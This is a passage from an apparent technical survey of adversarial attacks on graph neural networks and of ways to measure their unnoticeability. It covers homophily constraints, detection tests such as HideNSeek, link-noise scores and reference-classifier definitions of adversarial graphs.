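where $\mathcal N(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours and $d$ now means the number of links. The vector $r_u$ combines the neighbours' features with the same kind of weighting as a GCN. The fraction is the cosine similarity between $r_u$ and the node's own features, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they are opposed. Chen and colleagues used features because an attacker does not know all the labels, which edge homophily would require.

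For example, suppose features lie between $-1$ and 1, and a node with features $(1, 0)$ has two neighbours. The neighbours have features $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and each has two links. The node's homophily is 0.89. If an attacker links the node to an existing node with features $(0, 1)$, which then has three links, the homophily falls to 0.74. If the attacker instead injects a neighbour with features $(-1, 1)$ and a single link, the homophily falls to 0.24.

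Chen and colleagues explain this difference by matching the two kinds of attack edge by edge. Wherever an editing attacker would link $u$ to $v$, an injecting attacker can add a new node $w$ linked to both, choose its features so that the effect on $u$ is the same, and then keep adjusting $w$ to do more damage. For a GNN without non-linear functions, they proved that adjusting $w$ by gradient steps never makes it more similar to $u$ and usually makes it less similar. Consistent with this, their plots for real graphs show a separate group of nodes at homophily values outside the original distribution after an injection attack, whereas edge edits shifted the distribution only slightly.

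A defender can therefore counter injection attacks simply by cutting edges between dissimilar nodes. GNNGuard, a well-known defence, works roughly this way. On Cora, such defences kept accuracy above 83 per cent under every injection attack that Chen and colleagues tried, compared with 85.7 per cent on the clean graph.

### Homophily unnoticeability and its penalty

Chen and colleagues responded with a new constraint, homophily unnoticeability. If $\mathcal H_G$ is the distribution of $h_u$ over the nodes of the original graph and $\mathcal H_{G'}$ the distribution after the attack, the attack is homophily-unnoticeable when

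$$m(\mathcal H_G, \mathcal H_{G'}) \le \Delta_{\mathcal H}.$$

Here $m$ measures the distance between two distributions (for example, it could be the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic), and $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$ is the largest shift allowed. The definition doesn't specify either, so whether an attack meets it can depend on how they are chosen.

Nettack applies the degree test as a hard constraint, but Chen and colleagues found that this approach does not carry over to homophily. An attacker who optimises features freely pushes all the injected nodes so far from their targets that a filter would discard every injected edge, and no attack would be left. They therefore built the constraint into the attacker's objective as a penalty, which they call the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). The attacker minimises

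$$\mathcal L_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\text{atk}}} h_u,$$

where a lower $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$ means more damage, $V_{\text{atk}}$ is the set of injected nodes, and $\lambda$ sets how much similarity counts against damage.

The penalty is not equivalent to the definition. It averages only over the injected nodes, does not guarantee any particular value of $\Delta_{\mathcal H}$, and always rewards more similarity, even beyond what is normal for the graph. Chen and colleagues use evasion of similarity-based defences as a rough check that the constraint holds. An attack that passes this check evades those defences but may still be noticeable by other means.

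The penalty makes a large difference against those defences. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of whichever similarity-based defence did best. TDGIA is an earlier attack that uses a rule of thumb to pick vulnerable targets, and ATDGIA is Chen and colleagues' variant of it. Computers is a graph of products that customers bought together, and Arxiv is a citation network of preprints.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Computers | Arxiv |
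|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.7 | 74.9 | 93.2 | 70.8 |
| TDGIA | 83.4 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 64.5 |
| TDGIA with penalty | 57.0 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 49.4 |
| ATDGIA | 83.1 | 74.7 | 86.0 | 67.0 |
| ATDGIA with penalty | 42.2 | 61.1 | 80.9 | 45.6 |
| Network that ignores all links | 61.8 | 65.6 | 84.1 | 52.5 |

With the penalty, both attacks lower the accuracy of even the best of these defences below that of a plain neural network, which injected nodes cannot affect because it ignores the graph. The gain is much smaller when averaged over all the models that Chen and colleagues tested on Cora, where the penalty lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 to 6.3 points, depending on the attack. Against the most robust models, which also used layer normalisation and training on attacked graphs, ATDGIA with the penalty still left 76.9 per cent accuracy on Cora. A larger $\lambda$ weakened the attack on a GCN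 with no defence.

### Where the measure discriminates

In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback on six data sets and introduced QUGIA, an attack that needs no penalty. QUGIA gives each injected node a copy of the target's features and links it to the target and some of the target's neighbours. It then queries the victim model to find a small number of feature changes that cause errors. Because the injected node starts as a copy, it stays similar to its neighbours.

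The table shows their results with injected nodes equal to 5 per cent of the graph, averaged over three undefended and three defended models. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, probably counting only nodes that the models classified correctly before the attack, since weak attacks leave the figures close to 100. The continuous versions of Cora and Citeseer come from a robustness benchmark that reworked the data sets.

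| Graph | Models | TDGIA | TDGIA with penalty | QUGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, word features | undefended | 89.9 | 92.9 | 81.5 |
| | defended | 98.4 | 90.9 | 81.8 |
| Citeseer, word features | undefended | 94.7 | 98.5 | 83.5 |
| | defended | 99.4 | 97.5 | 83.9 |
| Cora, continuous features | undefended | 87.4 | 92.9 | 76.5 |
| | defended | 98.9 | 90.2 | 74.2 |
| Citeseer, continuous features | undefended | 89.1 | 93.0 | 79.7 |
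| | defended | 99.6 | 92.1 | 79.9 |

The penalty weakened TDGIA by 3 to 6 points on undefended models. It weakened another attack, AGIA, by less than 2 points on these four graphs, so the effect depends heavily on the attack. QUGIA did about equally well with and without defences, which suggests that staying similar to the neighbours need not weaken an attack. The comparison favours QUGIA somewhat, because it could query the victim model, while TDGIA and AGIA worked from a stand-in model with the same architecture.

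Liu and colleagues also plotted node-centric homophily for Cora with word features and Citeseer with continuous ones. TDGIA moved the distribution well away from the original, and the penalty brought it back, though less successfully for word features. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because gradients are a poor guide when a feature can only be 0 or 1. QUGIA stayed close to the original distribution on both graphs, apart from moving a few Citeseer nodes from about 0.9 to about 0.7. The measure separates carelessly optimised injections from the clean graph, but it would not flag a near-duplicate of an existing paper, which a database administrator might notice.

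An attack can also raise homophily. Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues (2023), in *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning*, injected nodes disguised as members of one class so that a retrained model would misclassify another. Their attack shifted similarities upwards on Citeseer and concentrated them around a single value on Cora. When the number of injected nodes was a tenth of the size of the target class, a GCN still classified 71 per cent of that class correctly on Cora and 73 per cent on Citeseer. For EGNNGuard, a faster version of GNNGuard, that figure fell from 82 to 9 per cent on Cora and from 73 to zero on Citeseer.

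The defence had made matters far worse. Sharma and colleagues believe that it cut genuine edges because the injected ones looked more similar. Comparing whole distributions, as Chen and colleagues' definition requires, could have revealed the shift, which a defence that only removes edges below a similarity threshold cannot detect.

In other cases homophily hardly changes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) attacked models in which every node can use information from every other node. Some of their data were retweet graphs, one per news story, which the models classified as real or fake news. The attacker could attach users from other graphs in the data set, leaving their real features unchanged. With a budget of 10 per cent of the edges, such an attack cut the accuracy of one model, Graphormer, on celebrity news from 98 to 38 per cent.

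Foth and colleagues computed node-centric homophily at budgets of 5 and 25 per cent and found no marked shift towards lower values. On the celebrity stories, larger budgets mostly raised it. No attacked graph had a value below the training minimum, so removing nodes below that threshold would have had no effect. They suggest that neighbours in these graphs are already very similar, and that the differences the models use to detect fake news do not show up in an overall cosine similarity. This is plausible because the cosine similarity of long feature vectors can stay high while the few entries that matter change. Node-centric homophily is therefore useful mainly against attackers who invent features rather than borrow real ones.

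### When the features are readable text

In many graphs, the node features are numbers computed from text, such as a paper's abstract or a user's posts. Most injection attacks choose these numbers directly, although a real attacker would have to upload a document. In *Intruding with Words*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024) were the first to require the attacker to produce text, so a person can read an injected node and judge whether it is coherent.

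They first tried running an ordinary attack and converting the resulting vectors back into text with a model trained for that purpose. Their text-embedding model turns every text into a vector of length 1, so they restricted the attack to such vectors, but most of these still correspond to no normal text. On Cora, the recovered text's embedding had an average cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the vector the attack had chosen. Adding Chen and colleagues' penalty raised this to 0.67 because it pulled the injected vectors towards those of real papers, but the text was still incoherent.

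Their second method was to ask GPT-3.5 for text that would confuse a classifier, such as an abstract on sport or history, or a paper supposedly combining rule learning, neural networks and probabilistic methods. The text was readable, but the attacks were weak. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy under the strongest version of each attack.

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
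| No attack | 87.2 | 75.9 | 87.9 |
| Numbers chosen freely | 31.1 | 21.5 | 38.3 |
| Numbers converted into text | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.6 |
| Text written by GPT-3.5 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 75.4 |

On Cora, requiring readable text reduced the damage from 56 points to about 6. Results for attacks that inject arbitrary numbers are therefore a poor guide to what someone uploading documents could do, at least with the language models of 2024. A third method did better by first choosing harmful words and then having a language model write a text around them. It was less effective when the defender used a different text embedding, and classifiers based on large language models resisted it well.

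Later attacks have narrowed the gap by planning text and links together. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) has a language model write candidate texts, then chooses where to attach them. *GRAPHTEXTACK* (2025) found that changing only the text or only the structure did modest harm to GNNs that use language-model features, and it searches for changes to both at once.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement of plausibility so far in *S-GAP*. They had a language model rate the plausibility of each link on Cora as low, medium or high, given the texts at its two ends. Earlier attacks produced far more low-plausibility links than the clean graph contains, whether they injected nodes or edited existing ones. This check resembles node-centric homophily, but it can capture reasons for a link that cosine similarity misses, such as a biology paper citing the statistical method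 it uses.

Their own attack begins with a written plan for each target, stating which part of its subject to keep and what contrary content to add. Language-model agents then use the same plan to write the text and choose the links. Its ratings were much closer to those of the clean graph, and it succeeded about 7 per cent more often on average than the strongest earlier attacks. A language model gave the ratings, and the victim models were also built on language models, so human readers might still spot links that both the rater and the victims accept.

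Coherent text can also change the target's correct label. In one version of this attack, the attacker rewrites the target's text as well as its links. If a paper on neural networks is rewritten to discuss genetic algorithms at length and cite papers on them, each new citation is plausible because the paper's subject has changed. A reader could find nothing odd and still give the paper a different label.

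## How much the statistical tests miss

The tests on degrees, clustering and homophily all assume an observer who has a clean copy of the graph and could therefore find the changed edges directly. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) withholds the original graph from its detector because having it would make detection trivial.

The tests are useful only if they approximate what a more realistic observer would notice. That observer has no clean copy of the graph for comparison and has to judge the graph on its own, either as a whole or piece by piece.

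*Fast In-Spectrum Graph Watermarks* (2025) tried the whole-graph approach. Its method hides a mark in a graph by flipping a few edges, so that the owner can recognise a leaked copy. To test whether the marks were detectable, the researchers trained a GNN to separate marked graphs from unmarked ones by their degree sequences. The GNN could not tell them apart when the marks changed between 0.034 and 3.4 per cent of the edges. The researchers tried only one classifier, adapted from a software tutorial, but the result suggests that a trained model does not help much when its only input is degrees.

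Other detection methods check individual nodes or edges. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) scores each node by how well it fits its surroundings and uses the scores of legitimate nodes to set the alarm threshold. On two data sets, most of the nodes from four kinds of attack scored below a single threshold. The attack that came closest to evading detection was the only one that connected its nodes to legitimate, well-connected nodes.

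### Bypassing the tests

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, measured how easily an attacker can evade an observer who has the clean graph. They examined four noticeability measures: the likelihood-ratio test on degrees, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on degrees, clustering coefficients and node-centric homophily. They call a measure bypassable if an attacker can greatly lower its score and still do about as much damage.

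Jo and colleagues ran a two-stage attack on Cora. They first used PGD, without regard to noticeability, to generate four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed. They then chose edges from this pool one at a time, always taking the one that kept a given noticeability measure lowest, until the budget ran out. They repeated this for each measure at budgets of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 per cent of the graph's edges, and compared the results with ordinary PGD.

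Choosing edges in this way lowered the noticeability scores by 64 to 100 per cent, and by at least 97 per cent for three of the four measures. The attack's effect on accuracy shrank by at most 2 percentage points, and it grew slightly when the attacker minimised the clustering measure or the likelihood ratio.

This is probably because a large pool contains many edges that do similar damage, and each measure rules out few combinations of them. For example, the attacker can keep the likelihood ratio low just by picking edges whose effects on the average log-degree cancel. The attacker in these experiments had to satisfy only one measure at a time. An observer who applied all four at once would presumably be harder to evade.

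### Attacks that the tests overlook

A measure can also fail by staying near zero until the attack is large, which Jo and colleagues call overlooking. The two failures can occur separately. If an attacker can lower a score from very high to moderately high without weakening the attack, the measure is bypassable, but this is not overlooking because the score is still well above zero.

To test whether the measures overlook attacks, they gave the attacker a pool of PGD edges equal to 20 per cent of Cora's edges and again added them in the order that kept the measure lowest. The scores stayed near zero until the attacker had added 5 to 12 per cent. None of the four measures showed a significant difference at the 0.05 level until the added edges passed 10 per cent, or about 528 edges.

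The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on degrees can miss 528 edges added to Cora. With Cora's 2,708 nodes, the test rejects once the number of nodes at or below some degree has changed by about 100. The added edges raise the nodes' degrees by 1,056 in total, so an attacker who only adds edges can stay under the limit by spreading the increases over at least 11 different degrees. Structack fails the test after far fewer added edges because it concentrates them on the nodes with the lowest degrees.

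The likelihood ratio result shows that the statistic moves very little, but not that Nettack's own constraint would allow a 10 per cent attack. Jo and colleagues marked significance at the usual 0.05 level, which corresponds to a statistic of 3.84, whereas Zügner and colleagues allowed only 0.004. An attack could therefore exceed the stricter limit while its score still looked close to zero on a plot.

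Researchers still use small budgets and similar statistics to support claims of unnoticeability. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) limits its attack to 5 per cent of the links and calls the changes unnoticeable after comparing statistics such as the average clustering coefficient and average path length before and after the attack. Jo and colleagues found that an attacker on Cora could keep summary statistics almost unchanged across a range of budgets that includes 5 per cent.

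### HideNSeek and its edge scorer

Jo and colleagues' alternative, HideNSeek, scores every edge separately. Its learnable edge scorer (LEO) takes the attacked graph and estimates how likely each edge is to belong to the original. It combines three modules:

- a GNN that works on the attacked graph as it stands;
- a second GNN that first builds its own graph, linking nodes it considers similar, so that it depends less on edges the attacker may have added;
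- a direct comparison of the two endpoints, such as the cosine similarity of their features.

Each module gives the edge a sub-score. A small network assigns each module a weight that depends on the edge's two endpoints, and LEO's final score is the weighted sum of the sub-scores. LEO can therefore rely on features for one pair of nodes and on graph structure for another.

LEO has to learn without knowing which edges the attack added. Jo and colleagues treat every edge in the attacked graph as a positive example and an equal number of randomly chosen unlinked pairs as negative examples. Some of the positives are attack edges, and training on them would teach the model to accept them. In each round of training, the method keeps only the positives that currently score highest. It leaves the negatives unfiltered, because a deleted edge is unlikely to be drawn from so many unlinked pairs.

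HideNSeek then summarizes the edge scores as one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). *GraphSAC* (2019), which detects anomalous nodes, interprets the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal node ranks above a normal one. In HideNSeek, it is the probability that a randomly chosen original edge scores higher than a randomly chosen added edge. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

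Suppose a graph has three original edges, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two added edges, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The original edge scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of an original and an added edge (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the graph had 300 original edges with the same mix of scores and still only two added ones, the AUROC would not change.

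HideNSeek measures how well the added edges can be told apart from the rest, so the share of edges that the attacker changed does not directly affect the score. Small attacks can therefore still score highly, and a single implausible edge in a graph of a million edges could score 1. At an attack rate of 2 per cent, HideNSeek already gave substantial scores, while the four older measures mostly stayed near zero. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older measures, because they estimate how much the graph has changed.

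The formula for the false-positive rate in the paper's appendix is wrong, because it would equal 1 at every step for any attack that only adds edges. Jo and colleagues presumably used the standard AUROC, which the main text describes.

### Results on six graphs

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring edges, using five attacks at a rate of 10 per cent. LEO came first or tied for first in 23 of the 28 combinations of graph and attack they could run. On Cora, its AUROC ranged from 0.87 against PGD to 0.94 against Structack.

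The table gives the AUROC of LEO and four simpler scorers against PGD, the attack on which LEO performed worst. One of the simpler scorers is the cosine similarity between the features of an edge's two endpoints. The other three are logistic regressions that use the same node properties as the statistical tests. LastFMAsia is a network of friendships between users of a music service, and Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages. The second column gives each graph's homophily.

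| Graph | Homophily | LEO | Cosine similarity | Degree | Clustering | Node homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.81 | 0.874 | 0.809 | 0.738 | 0.630 | 0.731 |
| Citeseer | 0.74 | 0.931 | 0.882 | 0.702 | 0.707 | 0.719 |
| Cora-ML | 0.79 | 0.930 | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.703 | 0.808 |
| LastFMAsia | 0.87 | 0.853 | 0.842 | 0.252 | 0.697 | 0.896 |
| Chameleon | 0.24 | 0.880 | 0.586 | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.829 |
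| Squirrel | 0.21 | 0.926 | 0.524 | 0.951 | 0.955 | 0.759 |

A simpler scorer beat LEO on each of the last three graphs. On Chameleon and Squirrel, degrees or clustering coefficients were enough to identify most of PGD's edges, although tests based on the same properties had missed large attacks on Cora. The older tests therefore seem to miss attacks partly because they pool all the nodes into one distribution, which hides where the unusual values are.

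No simple scorer did well everywhere. Cosine similarity was close to guessing on Chameleon and Squirrel, where linked pages usually belong to different classes. The degree model scored 0.252 on LastFMAsia, so it usually rated PGD's edges as more genuine than the real ones. LEO scored at least 0.85 on every graph and attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would probably value that consistency more than a few extra points against PGD.

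LEO detects edges that look out of place, whatever their effect on the classifier, so a high score does not mean that an edge is harmful. On Cora, its AUROC was 0.894 for both random additions and Metattack. Yet Hussain and colleagues found that, at a 5 per cent budget, random additions lowered a GCN's accuracy by about 3 points and Metattack lowered it by nearly 7. Xu and colleagues wanted their detector to ignore random edges and flag only malicious ones, and they report that it did, unlike the older detectors they compared it with.

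Jo and colleagues also built a version for features, which scores each word in each paper with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. They tested it on Cora against Metattack and RWCS, an attack that alters node features. At attack rates from 4 to 16 per cent, its AUROC was about 0.94 for Metattack and rose from 0.77 to 0.94 for RWCS. A score based on Zügner and colleagues' co-occurrence rule had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 for Metattack and 0.52 to 0.63 for RWCS.

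### Attackers who know the scorer

To test whether HideNSeek can itself be bypassed, Jo and colleagues used PGD to generate one set of attack edges for each graph, equal to 10 per cent of its existing edges. They added these edges both in random order and in the order that kept the measure being tested lowest, then calculated how much the second order reduced noticeability at the same level of damage. On LastFMAsia, the reduction was 85 per cent smaller for HideNSeek than for the next-best measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on degrees. On the graph where HideNSeek had the smallest advantage, their figures imply that the reduction was about 28 per cent smaller.

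This test is fairly easy on LEO. Both attackers end up with the same edges, so the careful one gains only from the order in which it adds them. An attacker who took LEO into account when generating the edges might do better. Reporting a fall in AUROC as a percentage can also understate the loss, because random guessing scores 0.5, not 0. A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 is a 22 per cent drop, but it removes half of the advantage over guessing.

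Xu and colleagues used their detector to score every pair of nodes in the clean graph, and let the attacker add edges only between the least suspicious quarter of pairs. Attacks that added a single edge on Cora then succeeded 7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.5 per cent without the restriction, and in most of their other tests the success rate fell by more than half. The statistical tests did not lower success rates by a comparable amount. Adding edges changes the detector's scores, so even these attackers could not be sure of escaping detection.

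An attacker can also make false edges look normal by adding several to the same node. Xu and colleagues describe a node with three neighbours, all in one class. One false edge to a node in another class stands out, but after three edges to that class, half of the neighbours belong to it, and each false edge resembles the other two. A detector that checks whether an edge fits its surroundings may then accept all three.

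This effect appeared with the Katz index, an older measure that counts the routes between two nodes and gives longer routes less weight. For attacks that added several links directly to one Cora paper, the index's AUROC was 0.80 when the paper had at most five links but 0.39 when it had more than 15. The attacker could add as many links as the target already had, so the well-connected papers received the most false links.

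EDoG deals with this by combining three scores. The first comes from a model trained to rebuild small pieces of the graph, most of which contain no false edges. The second comes from the same model after a link predictor has removed the most suspicious half of the edges. The third comes from a detector that flags edges whose endpoints have an unusual mix of classes among their neighbours, and EDoG uses it only when the two endpoints have more than six links in total. Used alone, this detector reached 0.91 on the Cora papers with more than 15 links.

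The full combination performed less well when the type of attack was unknown. For single edges, its AUROC averaged 0.86 over three graphs, compared with 0.85 for the Katz index. For several edges at one target, its average was 0.76, compared with 0.62 for the Katz index. The samples were also small, with 6 to 20 target nodes per graph for each type of targeted attack.

### What an evaluator and a defender can use

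Calculating HideNSeek's final number requires knowing which edges the attacker added, because AUROC compares their scores with those of the original edges. A researcher who created the attack knows this, as does an attacker checking an attack before using it, but a defender doesn't. HideNSeek is undefined on an untouched graph, which has no added edges to rank. It is also undefined for an attack that only deletes edges, although deletions can change a prediction too.

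LEO avoids this limitation because it trains on the attacked graph alone. Jo and colleagues used it as a defence by removing the lowest-scoring edges before training a classifier. At a 10 per cent attack rate, this improved the accuracy of an ordinary GCN and of two models designed to resist attacks. One of those two, MedianGCN, was up to 12.4 per cent more accurate than with the best competing filter. A real defender would not know the attack rate and would have to guess how many edges to remove.

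Even a good ranking can produce many false alarms. Suppose a scorer flags 70 per cent of added edges and 10 per cent of original ones, which is plausible for an AUROC of about 0.9. If an attacker has added 10 per cent to Cora's 5,278 edges, the scorer flags about 370 added edges and 528 original ones. If the attacker has added only 2 per cent, it flags about 74 added edges and 528 original ones, so only about one alarm in eight is correct. HideNSeek would give both attacks the same score, although the smaller one would be much harder to deal with.

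A single conspicuous false link can leave a well-supported label intact, so detecting an edge does not show whether the target's class has changed. HideNSeek therefore does not measure semantic preservation, although it is a stronger measure of unnoticeability than the older tests.

### Measuring the strength of each edge

Some per-edge scores measure how much an edge affects the classifier instead of how suspicious it looks. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a score for new links to a given target $u$. They call it link noise and, after dropping terms that are the same for every candidate, define it as

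$$\widetilde{LN}(u,v) = \frac{-\sum_i h_{u,i}\,\log h_{v,i}}{\sqrt{|\mathcal N_v| + 1}}.$$

Here $h_{u,i}$ is the probability that node $u$ belongs to class $i$, according to a stand-in GCN that the attacker has trained, and $|\mathcal N_v|$ is the number of neighbours of $v$, counting $v$ itself. The numerator is large when the GCN predicts different classes for the two nodes. The denominator reflects how a GCN averages over neighbours, giving less weight to those with many links.

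For example, suppose there are two classes and the GCN gives the target probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A candidate with two existing links and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 has a noise of 1.04. With 98 links, its noise would be only 0.21, close to the 0.16 of a two-link candidate with the same probabilities as the target. So a link to a hub in the wrong class may add little more noise than a link to a paper with few links in the right class.

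Fang and colleagues tested the score by using it to choose which links to add to each target, adding as many as the target already had. On Cora, adding the noisiest links made a GCN misclassify 75 per cent of the targets, compared with 90 per cent for Nettack. The figure rose to 97 per cent when they used noise to shortlist candidates and then searched for the combination that most reduced the GCN's confidence in the correct class. Link noise is therefore useful for narrowing the search but predicts the combined effect of several links poorly. Fang and colleagues restrict the score to added links on homophilic graphs.

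*Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) gives a defender a related score that needs neither the clean graph nor the true labels. The defender removes each edge on its own and uses guessed labels to calculate how much a bound on the classifier's error changes. The defender then prunes edges with large scores, assuming that attackers tend to add influential edges. The score does not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, so an edge that strongly supports the correct class can also score high.

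On citation networks, stronger attacks are probably also more noticeable, because links between dissimilar papers are both harmful and unusual. But link noise does not measure whether an observer would notice the changes. Fang and colleagues call their changes unnoticeable solely because they stay within a budget, even though that budget lets them double a target's links. Their two strongest attacks chose no nodes from the target's own class on Cora or PubMed, and at most 1 per cent on Citeseer. A paper with four links could end up with eight, half of them to papers on other subjects. Link noise estimates how strongly those new neighbours affect the prediction, but not whether the prediction should have changed.

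## Semantic preservation and the need for a reference classifier

An attacker can keep a noticeability measure exactly constant while replacing the evidence for one class with evidence for another. Gosch and colleagues constructed such attacks for degrees and assortativity, and gave a looser argument for homophily. They then defined an adversarial graph using a second classifier to determine when the class has changed.

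### Swaps that leave the statistics unchanged

An endpoint swap, like those that redirected paper P's links to genetic algorithms, replaces two edges $(i,j)$ and $(u,v)$ with $(i,v)$ and $(u,j)$ and leaves every node's degree unchanged. The four nodes must be distinct and the new edges must not already exist, though Gosch and colleagues do not state these conditions. If $i$ and $j$ belong to one class and $u$ and $v$ to another, the swap turns two same-class links into two cross-class links. Enough such swaps can turn a homophilic graph into one where most links join different classes.

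A swap uses four units of the global budget and two units of each affected node's local budget. On Cora, a budget of 5 per cent allows 263 edge changes, or 65 swaps. These would lower edge homophily only from 0.81 to 0.79, but they could affect 260 papers, nearly a tenth of the graph. Each of those papers would lose a link to a paper in its own subject and gain one to a paper in another, and neither degree test would detect a change.

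An attacker who controls only $i$'s account cannot carry out the swap, because it deletes the link between $u$ and $v$. Swaps can also break up triangles, which a test of clustering might detect.

An attacker can also preserve degree assortativity by choosing two edges whose endpoints have the same pair of degrees. Suppose $i$ and $u$ have two links each, and $j$ and $v$ have three. Both before and after the swap, two edges join a two-link node to a three-link node. The assortativity coefficient depends only on how many edges join each pair of degrees, so it does not change, and the noticeability measure that Li and colleagues built from it is exactly zero. Such pairs of edges are easy to find because most nodes have few links.

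Assortativity can also change while the evidence about classes stays the same. Suppose all four papers are about probabilistic methods, one edge joins two papers with eight links each, and the other joins two papers with two links each. After the swap, each edge joins an eight-link paper to a two-link paper. Assortativity falls, but every paper still has as many links to its own subject as before. *AHSG* (Yuan, Pei and Yang, 2024) describes constraints on such graph properties as necessary but not sufficient for preserving semantics. This within-class swap shows that they are not necessary, though the cross-class swaps confirm that they are not sufficient.

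Node-centric homophily, proposed by Chen and colleagues, depends on features as well as links, so no simple swap preserves it exactly. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that an attacker can nearly preserve it by linking the target to nodes of another class whose features most resemble the target's. Such nodes exist whenever the features of the classes overlap. In one set of their two-class random graphs, the best possible classifier that ignored links was right 76.5 per cent of the time. Among 500 nodes of the other class, nearly 120 would therefore look more like members of the target's class. An attack on a target with few links may need only one or two of them. The argument requires a large graph and a small budget, and Gosch and colleagues do not use it to quantify how much the measure would change.

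Ordinary attacks might seldom do what these constructions show is possible, so Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without the degree test on random graphs of about 1,000 nodes, with communities and power-law degrees. They measured over-robustness, where a model keeps its old prediction after the class has changed. Over-robustness should have fallen if the test excluded class-changing graphs, but it stayed almost the same for every model they tried, at every budget from one edge to two more than the target's degree. The test raised it in one case, a GCN on graphs with almost uninformative features. Nettack makes only a few edits per target, so the test probably blocked few of them. The experiment covers only one attack on synthetic graphs, but its results are consistent with the constructions.

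### Defining an adversarial graph by a reference classifier

The idea of using a second classifier as the standard came from work on images. In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) objected to the usual definition, under which any small change that alters a prediction is adversarial. That definition assumes that the true label is the same everywhere near the original image, so it penalises a classifier for correctly changing its prediction when the label changes. They reproduced images in which a small perturbation, such as altering 4.5 per cent of the pixels, had changed the true label. In their definition, a change is adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision for images, gives the same answer before and after it.

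Gosch and colleagues adapted this definition to graphs, where the classification of one node may depend on all the others. Let $f$ be the model under test, $g$ the reference classifier, $G$ the clean graph, and $\tilde G$ a graph from the perturbation set. Then $\tilde G$ is adversarial for $f$ at node $v$ if

$$f(G)_v = g(G)_v, \qquad g(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v, \qquad f(\tilde G)_v \ne g(G)_v.$$

In words, the model and the reference classifier agree on the clean graph, and changing the graph alters the model's prediction but not the reference classifier's.

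The earlier example of paper P, whose three links all lead to papers on probabilistic methods, shows what each condition excludes. The reference classifier here is a simple rule that gives P the most common class among its neighbours. The table shows one case that meets all three conditions and three that each fail exactly one.

| Attacker's change | Reference, before → after | GNN, before → after | Condition that fails |
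|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one link to genetic algorithms | probabilistic → probabilistic | probabilistic → genetic | none |
| Adds one link to genetic algorithms | probabilistic → probabilistic | theory → theory | agreement on the clean graph |
| Replaces all three links with links to genetic algorithms | probabilistic → genetic | probabilistic → genetic | unchanged reference |
| Adds one link to genetic algorithms | probabilistic → probabilistic | probabilistic → probabilistic | different answer from the model |

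A GNN that classifies P as a theory paper both before and after the change is wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error, and ordinary accuracy already counts it. However, because an adversarial example requires agreement on the clean graph, a classifier that disagrees with the reference on every graph has no adversarial examples. A classifier that always gives the same answer has none either, because if it agrees with the reference before the change and the reference's answer stays the same, it still agrees afterwards. Gosch and colleagues point out both cases. A count of adversarial examples therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

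Agreeing with the reference is also different from being correct. If the reference misclassifies a node on the clean graph and the model classifies it correctly, no change to the graph can count as adversarial for the model at that node.

Unlike the conventional definition, this one requires the reference classifier's prediction to stay the same. This leaves a gap when there are more than two classes. Suppose the attacker replaces all of P's links with links to papers on genetic algorithms, and the GNN's prediction switches to theory. Theory is wrong whether judged by the reference's original prediction or its new one. The graph is not adversarial, because the reference's prediction changed, and the model is not over-robust, because its own prediction changed too. This case cannot arise in Gosch and colleagues' random graphs, which have only two classes, but it can on Cora.

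The choice of reference also affects what a robust model learns. A Bayes-optimal classifier picks the most likely class given the data. Suggala and colleagues proved that if the reference is Bayes-optimal, a classifier that minimises ordinary and adversarial error together is also Bayes-optimal, so robustness does not reduce accuracy. Gosch and colleagues proved a similar result for a node newly added to a graph. With any other reference, the two aims can conflict, because minimising ordinary error favours the most likely class, while minimising adversarial error favours the reference's prediction even when it is wrong.

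### Tasks with a computable answer

For some graph problems, an algorithm can compute the exact answer and so serve as the reference classifier. Dai and colleagues used the task of counting a graph's connected components, the separate pieces that make it up. They generated 15,000 random graphs, 5,000 each with one, two and three components, and trained a GNN called structure2vec to predict the number of components. A single traversal of a graph gives the true count, so they could reject any edit that changed it.

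In this task, the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the label changes, because one new edge between two components changes it but any number of new edges inside a component does not. Because the reference classifier filtered the edits, every wrong answer that an attack caused was a real mistake. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent for the smallest and largest graphs in the study, with two or five rounds of combining information from neighbours. The genetic algorithm uses the model's confidence to evolve a set of candidate edits, and the reinforcement-learning attack trains a model to choose edits.

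| Nodes | Rounds | No attack | Random edits | Genetic algorithm | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
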